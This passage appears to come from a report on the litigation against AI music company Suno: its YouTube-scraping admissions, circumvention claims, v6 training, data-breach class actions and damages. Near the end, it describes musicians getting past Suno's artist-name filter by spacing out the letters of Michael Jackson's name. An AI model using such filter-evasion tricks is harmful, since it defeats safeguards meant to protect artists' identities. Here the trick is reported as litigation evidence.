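Suno has been similarly guarded about the amount of data, which it asked the court to keep sealed. AI Musicpreneur reported that Suno's chief technology officer, Georg Kucsko, argued that rivals could use the number to benchmark their own systems. The figure of "over 100 million" files in the music disclosure reveals little about the total, since it is only a minimum and probably includes many songs made by Suno's users.

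### The yt-dlp admission

In May 2025, six months before the break-in and 14 months before 404 Media's report, Suno first admitted taking audio from YouTube. The admission came during discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must answer the other's questions and hand over evidence. In his order of 18 August 2026, Saylor named two of the open-source tools Suno said it had used, YT-DL and YT-DLP.

After the leak, Suno formally admitted in its answer of 1 September that some of its training audio came from YouTube through YT-DLP. Music Business Worldwide counted five other places in the document where Suno admits getting audio from the site. The admission matters more than a statement to the press because a company generally cannot dispute later in the same case what it has admitted in its answer.

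The leak probably did not cause the admission. Suno filed its answer a week after the labels filed their amended complaint, and court rules required it to respond to each allegation. It had already told the labels the same thing, so it could hardly deny it. Udio, which has the same law firm, made a similar admission on 29 April, before the leak. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio admits to scraping YouTube audio for AI training* quotes Udio as saying it had acquired some of its training data with yt-dlp.

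In its carefully worded admission, Suno says several times that it obtained the audio itself, but its sentence about YT-DLP does not identify who ran the program. This could allow Suno to say that a contractor did the downloading. There is no other sign that this happened, and the wording may just be a lawyer's habit. The September answer also omits YT-DL, an older program that Suno had named in 2025.

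On 20 October, Suno filed its answer to a second suit by Universal and Sony. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) reports that Suno again admitted obtaining YouTube audio with yt-dlp and denied that this was unlawful.

| Date | Where Suno made the statement | How it described the source of its music | Websites it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Answer to the labels' first complaint | The open internet, "abiding by paywalls" | None |
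| May 2025 | Written answers to the labels | Audio downloaded with YT-DL and YT-DLP | YouTube |
| July 2026 | Statement to 404 Media | "Publicly available music files" on third-party websites | None |
| 1 September 2026 | Answer to the labels' amended complaint | "Publicly available sources", including audio downloaded with YT-DLP | YouTube |
| 20 October 2026 | Answer in the labels' second suit | Includes YouTube audio obtained with YT-DLP | YouTube |
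| 2 December 2026 | California disclosure for music models | Mainly user content and licensed content | None |

In these statements, Suno named YouTube only when answering a direct question or allegation in a lawsuit. It has made no comparable admission about Deezer, Genius or Pond5. The labels' amended complaint is about YouTube, so Suno did not have to address the other sites in its answer.

### Suno's other defences

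Besides fair use, Suno argues copyright misuse. Under this doctrine, a court can refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner is using it improperly, for instance to break competition law, even if the defendant was not harmed. Suno alleges that the labels have used anticompetitive methods to extend an unlawful monopoly over music. If a court agreed, the labels could lose their copyright claims regardless of how Suno obtained the recordings. But Suno does not describe any specific anticompetitive act in its September answer. It has also used the same wording since August 2024, so this defense is not a response to the leak either.

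Suno also argues that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce the damages to as little as $200 per recording. This defence is hard to reconcile with its 2024 statement that its data "presumably" included the labels' recordings. Suno can reply that it knew whose music it was copying but believed the copying was lawful.

Suno's list of defences is a poor guide to what it thinks happened, because defendants routinely list every defence they may want to use later. For example, Suno says that the labels may have licensed the use, "by express or implied license", although much of its case is that it did not need a licence.

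### Did the downloading bypass a protection?

Suno's admission establishes how it got the audio, but not whether it broke the anti-circumvention rule. Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels’ Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Suno's lawyers accused the labels of confusing "accessing" songs on YouTube with "copying" them. The lawyers were arguing that YouTube's rolling cipher controls copying, not access.

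Saylor explained in his order that a protection can control access even if everyone is allowed in, as long as they have to go through an authorised process. He pointed out that, on Suno's reasoning, the encryption on DVDs would stop being an access control if film studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.

Suno would be in a better position if listeners could reach the music without going through the cipher. In a case about World of Warcraft, a court held that a protection on the game company's server did not control access to material that players could also open on their own computers. Another court reached a similar result for a database that people could open with a different program. Saylor saw no sign of such an alternative on YouTube, where the site's video player is the only authorised way to reach the music.

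Whether yt-dlp's downloading counts as circumvention also depends on how it handles the cipher. Courts have held that logging in with somebody else's password is not circumvention, because the intruder uses the password system in the normal way, though without permission. The public code of yt-dlp shows that it fetches the player program YouTube sends to ordinary browsers and runs that program's unscrambling routine. Suno can argue that this is like using a key that YouTube gives to every visitor.

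The labels can reply that YouTube gives the key to its own player, not to downloading programs. An appeals court accepted a similar argument about DVDs, holding that only authorised players had received the keys. Saylor left open which comparison is better, writing that the tools might fall in "a gray area in between".

Whether using yt-dlp counts as circumvention seems to be the closest question in the dispute. Suno's argument is stronger than it first appears, because yt-dlp does not need a secret stolen from YouTube. But under the law, circumvention includes unscrambling a work without the copyright owner's authority, and using YouTube's own routine does not show that the labels gave that authority.

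Suno also disputes the labels' right to bring the claim. Section 1203 of the Copyright Act allows a "person injured" by a violation of the anti-circumvention rule to sue, and Suno says the labels are not injured in that sense. The argument has some merit because the cipher belongs to YouTube, which is not a party to the case. The labels can answer that the cipher protects their recordings, and that they lose money when a company takes the files instead of paying for them.

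Judges have so far allowed such claims to continue in four cases against AI music companies. Judge Hellerstein allowed them in April 2026 in Sony's case against Udio, and in May in a case brought by independent musicians. The musicians' claim also covers Spotify, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026). Saylor allowed them in the labels' case against Suno on 18 August and in Justice's case two days later.

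Only two judges issued these rulings, and each relied on his own first ruling in his second case, so the rulings carry less weight than the same number of independent ones would. Both judges decided only whether the claims were plausible, assuming the allegations were true. Neither the Supreme Court nor the appeals court above Saylor has interpreted this part of the law, and no court has yet ruled on whether Suno broke it.

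### What Suno says about v6

Suno can now give a better answer to complaints about scraping by saying that it trained its current models on different music. Shulman (2026) wrote in *Introducing v6* that Suno had developed the models with partners including Warner, BMG and the music distributor Believe, but his announcement did not describe the training data. Brody told Music Business Worldwide, for *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, that Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on licensed music and user data, without any data from Universal or Sony.

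Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* reports that Brody declined to give specifics, though he repeated that the data differed from what Suno had used before. Warner chose which of its recordings to provide. At launch, Suno said it had begun adding BMG's music, while Believe said its participating artists' music "will be included". Much of the licensed music in the first version may therefore have come from Warner.

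Brody said that better engineering and tuning to users' preferences accounted for much of the model's improvement after it lost the recordings of two of the three largest music companies. Such tuning can make a large difference, but the labels think it is also how the old recordings get back into the models.

### The labels' reply

Universal and Sony filed their second suit on 18 September, nine days after the launch. Sun Media's *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (2026) reports that the labels called v6 "fruit of the poisonous tree". The phrase comes from US criminal law, where courts can exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search. The labels argue that Suno's user data comes from people using its older models, which Suno built by copying the labels' recordings. They say that training a new model on that data launders the infringement.

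Suppose a user asks for a sad country ballad. Suno's older model makes two versions, and the user keeps the second. Suno records that choice and uses it to train v6 to make music listeners like. The older model could make a convincing ballad only because it was trained on real ones, so v6 may pick up something from those recordings even if Suno never trains v6 on them.

How much v6 could learn this way depends on how Suno used the two versions. If Suno trained v6 to produce audio like the versions users preferred, v6 could inherit much of the older model's ability. If Suno used the users' choices only to build a program that scores songs, and then adjusted v6 to get higher scores, the older model's influence would be less direct. Suno has not said which method it used.

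Suno's descriptions of the user data also differ. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the data consists of preferences, not audio uploaded by users. According to Sun Media, a spokesperson referred to community interactions. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reports that Suno said it had trained v6 partly on users' creations, although this may be a loose paraphrase. The California disclosure lists user content, which Suno's terms define as including what users submit and the songs they generate. According to the disclosure, Suno also uses synthetic data, which is produced by AI.

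These descriptions can all be true if Suno trained v6 on songs its older models had generated but not on recordings users had uploaded. The labels would then be right about the facts, and Brody could be right that v6's training data contained nothing from Universal or Sony.

The legal argument is harder for the labels. US law protects only the actual recorded sounds, so Suno can argue that training on songs that contain none of those sounds copies nothing the labels own, even if the older model was unlawful. The comparison with illegal searches does not help the labels much, because the rule on such searches governs which evidence a court may hear, not who owns a piece of music.

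The labels have a better argument about remedies. If a court finds that Suno built its older models unlawfully, the labels can argue that Suno should not keep the benefits, including a successor that learned from them. Suno would reply that v6 owes most of its quality to licensed music and engineering. The court would then have to estimate how much v6 gained from the older models, which could be difficult even with full access to Suno's records.

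The audio fingerprints used to identify the labels' recordings in the older training data would be of limited use for this, because a newly generated country ballad would not normally match any existing recording. The labels would need to know which generated songs Suno used to train v6, which model made each one, and whether the training used the audio itself or only users' choices.

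## The lawsuits by users and by music companies

The July 2026 disclosures led directly to two lawsuits, both by Suno users over the stolen customer records. Musicians and music companies have filed more suits and are seeking far more money, but most of their evidence came from sources other than the hack. Some of them sued before the hack became public, and Universal and Sony had already inspected Suno's training data. Musicians filed the only complaint known to cite the leaked code, and their claims are not about copyright.

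### The users' class actions

Alec Pilavian, a Suno customer in Florida, sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 24 July 2026, four days after Have I Been Pwned listed the breach. Another user, Frank Rugnetta, had also sued in Massachusetts by 29 July. Both suits are proposed class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position if a judge approves the group. Pilavian wants to represent everyone in the United States whose data the hacker took. The size of that group is unknown because nobody has published a breakdown of the 55.3 million email addresses by country.

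Complete Music Update lists four claims by the users. The first is negligence, or failing to take reasonable care of the data. The second is breach of an implied contract, on the theory that a company that asks for personal details makes an unwritten promise to protect them. The third is breach of the duty of good faith that comes with any contract. The fourth is unjust enrichment, which in a case like this usually means that the company kept money it should have spent on security. Pilavian accuses Suno of relying on "cheap, ineffective security measures", according to Music Business Worldwide.

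None of these claims depends on the state notification laws. Even if Suno is right that it had no duty to tell most users about the breach, it could still lose if its security was careless and the users can prove that this harmed them.

Pilavian wants damages and a court order for at least ten years of credit monitoring, a service that warns people when somebody applies for a loan or card in their name. Credit monitoring is a poor match for most of the stolen data, because a thief cannot borrow money with an email address and it doesn't detect fake Suno emails. It would be somewhat more useful to the customers whose names, home addresses and partial card details were in the Stripe records.

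Suno's public defence is that the incident involved a limited amount of customer information and no full card numbers. Judges often combine suits that overlap this much, but as of early December 2026 there were no reports of a judge combining these two, a motion to dismiss either, or any ruling.

### What the users must show about harm

To sue for damages in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. The theft of a person's data does not always qualify. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to businesses. It held that the risk of somebody seeing the false label was not in itself an injury to the others.

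The appeals court that covers Massachusetts took a fairly generous view of who can sue over a data breach in *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023). Hackers had taken the names and Social Security numbers of more than 75,000 patients, and somebody had filed a false tax return in one patient's name. A second patient knew of no fraud against her, but the court let her sue too. It reasoned that the thieves had taken the data deliberately, that somebody had already misused part of it, and that Social Security numbers are especially useful for fraud. It also considered the time she had spent protecting herself.

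Suno's users can meet the first condition, since the hacker clearly meant to take the data and it later circulated publicly. The second is harder because nobody has reported a fraud that used the Suno records. The third is the biggest problem for a user who lost only an email address, which many people give to dozens of companies. A subscriber with a Stripe record has a better argument, although the last four digits of a card are much less dangerous than a Social Security number.

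The wording of the suits fits these tests. One complaint describes the risk of fraud as "certainly impending", the Supreme Court's phrase for a future injury that is imminent enough to count. It adds that users will have to spend more time and money protecting themselves, the kind of present harm that helped the second patient in *Webb*.

State courts can be stricter. *Illinois Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal Of Data Breach Class Action* (Maatman, Donoho and Schaller) describes a patient who lost because she could say only that an intruder may have seen her Social Security number. That decision does not bind a federal court in Massachusetts. Suno's users have better evidence that somebody took their data, but unlike the patient, they did not have Social Security numbers at stake.

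Even if the users have standing, they must also prove a loss to win on negligence, and Massachusetts law generally does not compensate purely financial losses through a negligence claim. The contract claims avoid this obstacle, but they suit subscribers better than free users because subscribers can argue that part of their monthly fee was for security Suno did not provide.

A judge may also refuse to let Pilavian represent the whole class if most of its members have no injury that a court recognises. A narrower class of customers with Stripe records would have a stronger case but would include tens of thousands of people at most.

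### The labels' attempt to add 61,026 recordings

Universal and Sony asked in May 2026 to add 61,026 recordings to the 560 in their 2024 suit. Their experts had found the additional recordings by fingerprinting Suno's training files. The companies made the request about two months before 404 Media's report, so it was not based on the leak. CMU's *Damages in major label lawsuit against Suno could top $9 billion* (2026) describes an increase from 560 recordings to 61,026, but the judge treated the 61,026 as additions, which would have brought the total to 61,586.

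The labels argued that they were only adding works to an existing claim and would need no further evidence from Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. Suno filed its *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Second Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026) on 4 June. In July, CMU's *Judge should block major label attempts to expand track lists* (2026) reported that Suno wanted Judge Saylor to follow the judge in the Udio case. In that case, Sony had asked to expand its list from 333 recordings to more than 30,000, and the judge had said it was too late.

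On 18 August, the same day he allowed the stream-ripping claim, Saylor refused the labels' request because he was concerned about delay. A ruling on fair use would probably settle the main issue, and he thought Suno was entitled to a timely one. He did not think the labels had asked for too much, writing that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*.

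He pointed out that the labels could bring a separate suit, which would probably also be assigned to him. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026), a post on a blog about AI copyright cases, describes a separate suit as the lesser of two unappealing options for him. Having two suits over the same conduct is untidy, but the first was close to the end of fact discovery. Music publishers suing Anthropic and the labels suing Udio had already ended up with two suits in the same way.

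### How the damages reach $9 billion

US law lets the owner of a registered copyright ask for statutory damages, which do not require proof of an actual loss. A court can normally award $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The labels' maximum is $150,000 multiplied by the number of recordings.

| Recordings | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
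|---|---|---|---|
| 560 in the first suit | $420,000 | $16.8 million | $84 million |
| 61,026 the labels tried to add | $45.8 million | $1.83 billion | $9.15 billion |
| 60,202 in the second suit | $45.2 million | $1.81 billion | $9.03 billion |

The highest figures are well above the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June 2026. To win that much, the labels would have to defeat the fair-use defence, prove that Suno acted wilfully, and persuade a jury to award the maximum for every recording. Each recording would also have to count as a separate work. Some courts treat an album as one work, which would greatly reduce the total, but the appeals court that reviews Saylor's rulings asks whether each part has economic value of its own, as songs that people can buy or stream individually usually do.

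Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which came to about $3,000 per book, is a more realistic guide to the possible cost. At that rate, Suno would owe about $182 million for the 60,762 recordings in the labels' two suits. It could probably pay that from the more than $400 million it raised in June, but the labels don't have to accept the rate the authors did.

The labels also want up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If Suno downloaded each of the 60,762 recordings once, and a court found every download unlawful, these damages could total about $152 million, a small fraction of the maximum damages for copyright infringement.

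### The second suit and Suno's request to pause it

The labels followed Saylor's suggestion on 18 September and filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings, 824 fewer than they had tried to add. The reason for the difference is not public. Nine Sony affiliates joined the three companies from the first suit, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The court assigned the case to Saylor.

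The labels say they identified these recordings through discovery in the first case, and that they had originally named only 560 as examples because Suno would not say what it had trained on. The list could not have come from the leaked code, since the published parts name no songs. PayAuthors' summary does not mention the leak. According to the summary, the labels quote Suno's own 2024 statement about its training data and cite a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. The Deezer figure is useful for the fair-use argument about markets because it suggests how much AI music competes with other recordings for listeners.

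On 30 October, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he had ruled on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno said the two cases involved the same claims, facts and defences. Suno argued that the first case might settle whether the training was fair use, whether AI songs can count as harming the market for the originals, and whether section 1201 covers YouTube's rolling cipher. It also promised to preserve the relevant data.

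Suno has a good chance of getting at least a partial pause, because Saylor wrote in August that a parallel case could wait for the fair-use ruling. Its argument is weakest on v6, because the labels' second suit also challenges how Suno trained its new models, which did not exist when the first suit began. A ruling about the original training would not necessarily decide whether Suno may train a new model on its older models' output. Suno is still selling v6, so a long pause would harm the labels more than a delay in resolving claims about past copying would.

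No ruling on the pause was known as of early December. The timetable for the first case suggests that the pause could be long. Saylor set 28 January 2027 for the first expert reports and 22 June 2027 for the motions that could decide the case without a trial, so a fair-use ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

### The complaint that cites the leaked code

On 31 August 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno in Massachusetts. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Isbell, Lowery and colleagues, 2026) accuses Suno of exploiting their identities. The musicians rely on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness, and on an Illinois law that protects biometric data such as voiceprints. A musician can bring these claims without owning any recordings.

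The musicians cite 404 Media's article on the leaked code to show that Suno collected music in bulk from YouTube Music, Deezer, Genius and other sources. They slightly overstate what Suno collected by including podcasts, which the published reporting shows only that Suno sought to download. More importantly, the leak supports only the first step of their argument. They also need to show that Suno trained its model to connect musicians' names with their sound, and the published code does not show this. The dataset labelled "ytm_tagged" might help them if its tags include artists' names, but nobody has reported what the tags contain.

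They also quote Suno's spokesperson, who was responding to reporters' questions about the hack, on keeping artist names out of training metadata and prompts. They then describe tests that they say contradict the spokesperson's statement. Typing Michael Jackson's name with a space between each letter produced two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a picture of a white glove. Typing "Guy Forsyth", the name of one of the plaintiffs, produced blues-rock.

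The tests are good evidence that Suno's filter was easy to get around, but weaker evidence about what its models were trained on. A song generator can use a separate language model to turn a prompt into lyrics and a description of the music, and the ordinary text used to train such a model would mention Jackson's glove. The part that makes the audio might then receive only a request for 1980s pop-funk. A Suno spokesperson has said the current models convert artists' names into general musical descriptions. A voice that listeners recognise as a particular singer's would be harder to explain this way, and the musicians say some of the songs evoke the voices of Buddy Guy and Tom Waits.

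Sixteen more musicians, including The Chicks, joined the suit on 24 November. The next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss it, as Houghton (2026) reported in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*. This was less of a victory than the headline suggests, because Kelley denied the motion, which had attacked the old complaint, in light of the new one. For example, Suno had argued that the four original plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, and several of the new plaintiffs live in those states. Suno can still ask her to dismiss the new complaint.

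### Jamendo, GEMA, SOCAN and the November suits

Jamendo sued on 29 June, 16 days before 404 Media's report, so the leak did not prompt its suit. The leak could help Jamendo's case, because the code 404 Media saw lists Jamendo as a source, and the amount of audio listed is about the same as that of the tracks in the suit. Jamendo would still have to show that Suno got those tracks from the dataset with the non-commercial licence.

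GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, won its case against Suno in the Munich Regional Court on 31 July. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that GEMA showed that prompts could make Suno reproduce songs such as "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The court rejected Suno's argument that its model had only learned patterns. It held that the European exception for text and data mining covers temporary copies for analysis, but not memorisation. Suno must disclose what it earned from the infringement and pay damages, but said it was considering an appeal.

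The ruling came 16 days after the leak, but as Green describes it, GEMA's proof was Suno's output, which anyone with an account could test. Green expects the precedent to help Universal and Sony in other countries. It will probably be of limited use in their US case, because GEMA was suing over compositions and US judges will apply a different test. Another difference is that the US case is about copies made for training, though the labels have reserved the right to claim that Suno's songs infringe if discovery shows the songs reuse parts of their recordings.

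In Canada, the music rights organisation SOCAN has accused Suno of copying and streaming songs from its repertoire without permission, according to the OECD's *SOCAN Sues Suno for AI-Generated Music Copyright Infringement*. The entry, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, does not connect the suit with the leak.

The owners of Elvis Presley's music rights sued Suno on 6 November, about two weeks after suing Anthropic (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno*). The owners of Eminem's music rights sued separately at about the same time. Both filed in federal court in California and want hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*. *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) lists claims of copyright infringement, circumvention and the removal of information that identifies a song's owner, plus a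 claim over Presley's voice and likeness.

It is not known whether either complaint cites the leaked code. The plaintiffs do not need the code to show that Suno took audio from YouTube, because Suno had admitted this in a public filing two months earlier. Where the suits were filed may matter more. Appeals from judges in California go to a different court than appeals from Saylor's rulings, so Suno could win on fair use or circumvention in one state and lose in the other.

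### How stolen files can matter in court

A complaint only has to make its accusation plausible, so a plaintiff can start a lawsuit without proof that would be admissible at trial, and plaintiffs often cite news reports. The leak is therefore most useful to people who have not yet seen any of Suno's internal documents, such as Isbell or an independent musician whose work is on Pond5. They can also use it to make more specific requests for documents. Suno would find it harder to refuse a request for the files behind the "deezer" label as vague than a request for everything it knows about its sources.

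Using the leaked code as evidence at trial is more difficult. A judge would normally not accept 404 Media's article as proof of what the code contains, because it is a second-hand account. The comments in the code could count as Suno's own statements if its engineers wrote them as part of their work. But the plaintiffs would first have to show that the files are genuine, and an anonymous hacker is unlikely to testify. The simplest solution is for the plaintiffs to ask Suno for its own copy of the code and use that instead of the stolen one.

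In a civil case, courts do not usually reject a document just because a stranger stole it, though they may punish a party that took part in the theft. The rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence applies mainly to the police. There is no sign that any plaintiff was involved in the Suno hack. News organisations have protection too. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a radio station could broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because the station had played no part in the recording.

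Of the plaintiffs, Universal and Sony need the leak least, since their stream-ripping claim already cites Suno's own written answers. But they could still use it to check what Suno had handed over in discovery. If Suno had not told them about the Bright Data proxies or the Deezer dataset, for example, they could have demanded an explanation and asked Bright Data for its records. They had about four months to do so before fact discovery on the stream-ripping claim closed on 20 November, but no public filing shows whether they did.

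The leak may also weaken Suno's case for secrecy. Courts usually restrict how the parties can use confidential documents from discovery, so the labels cannot freely publish what they found in the training data. But anyone can now read how many hours of audio Suno took from nine sources, which makes its request to keep the number of training files sealed harder to defend.

The publicity could start a three-year deadline for other copyright owners to sue. Most US courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. A composer whose music Suno took from Pond5 in early 2023 could say that the July 2026 report was the first sign of the copying. Suno would probably reply that the composer should have known by August 2024, when Suno told a court that it had trained on essentially all the music on the open internet. If a judge agreed with Suno, the composer would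 have until August 2027 to sue.
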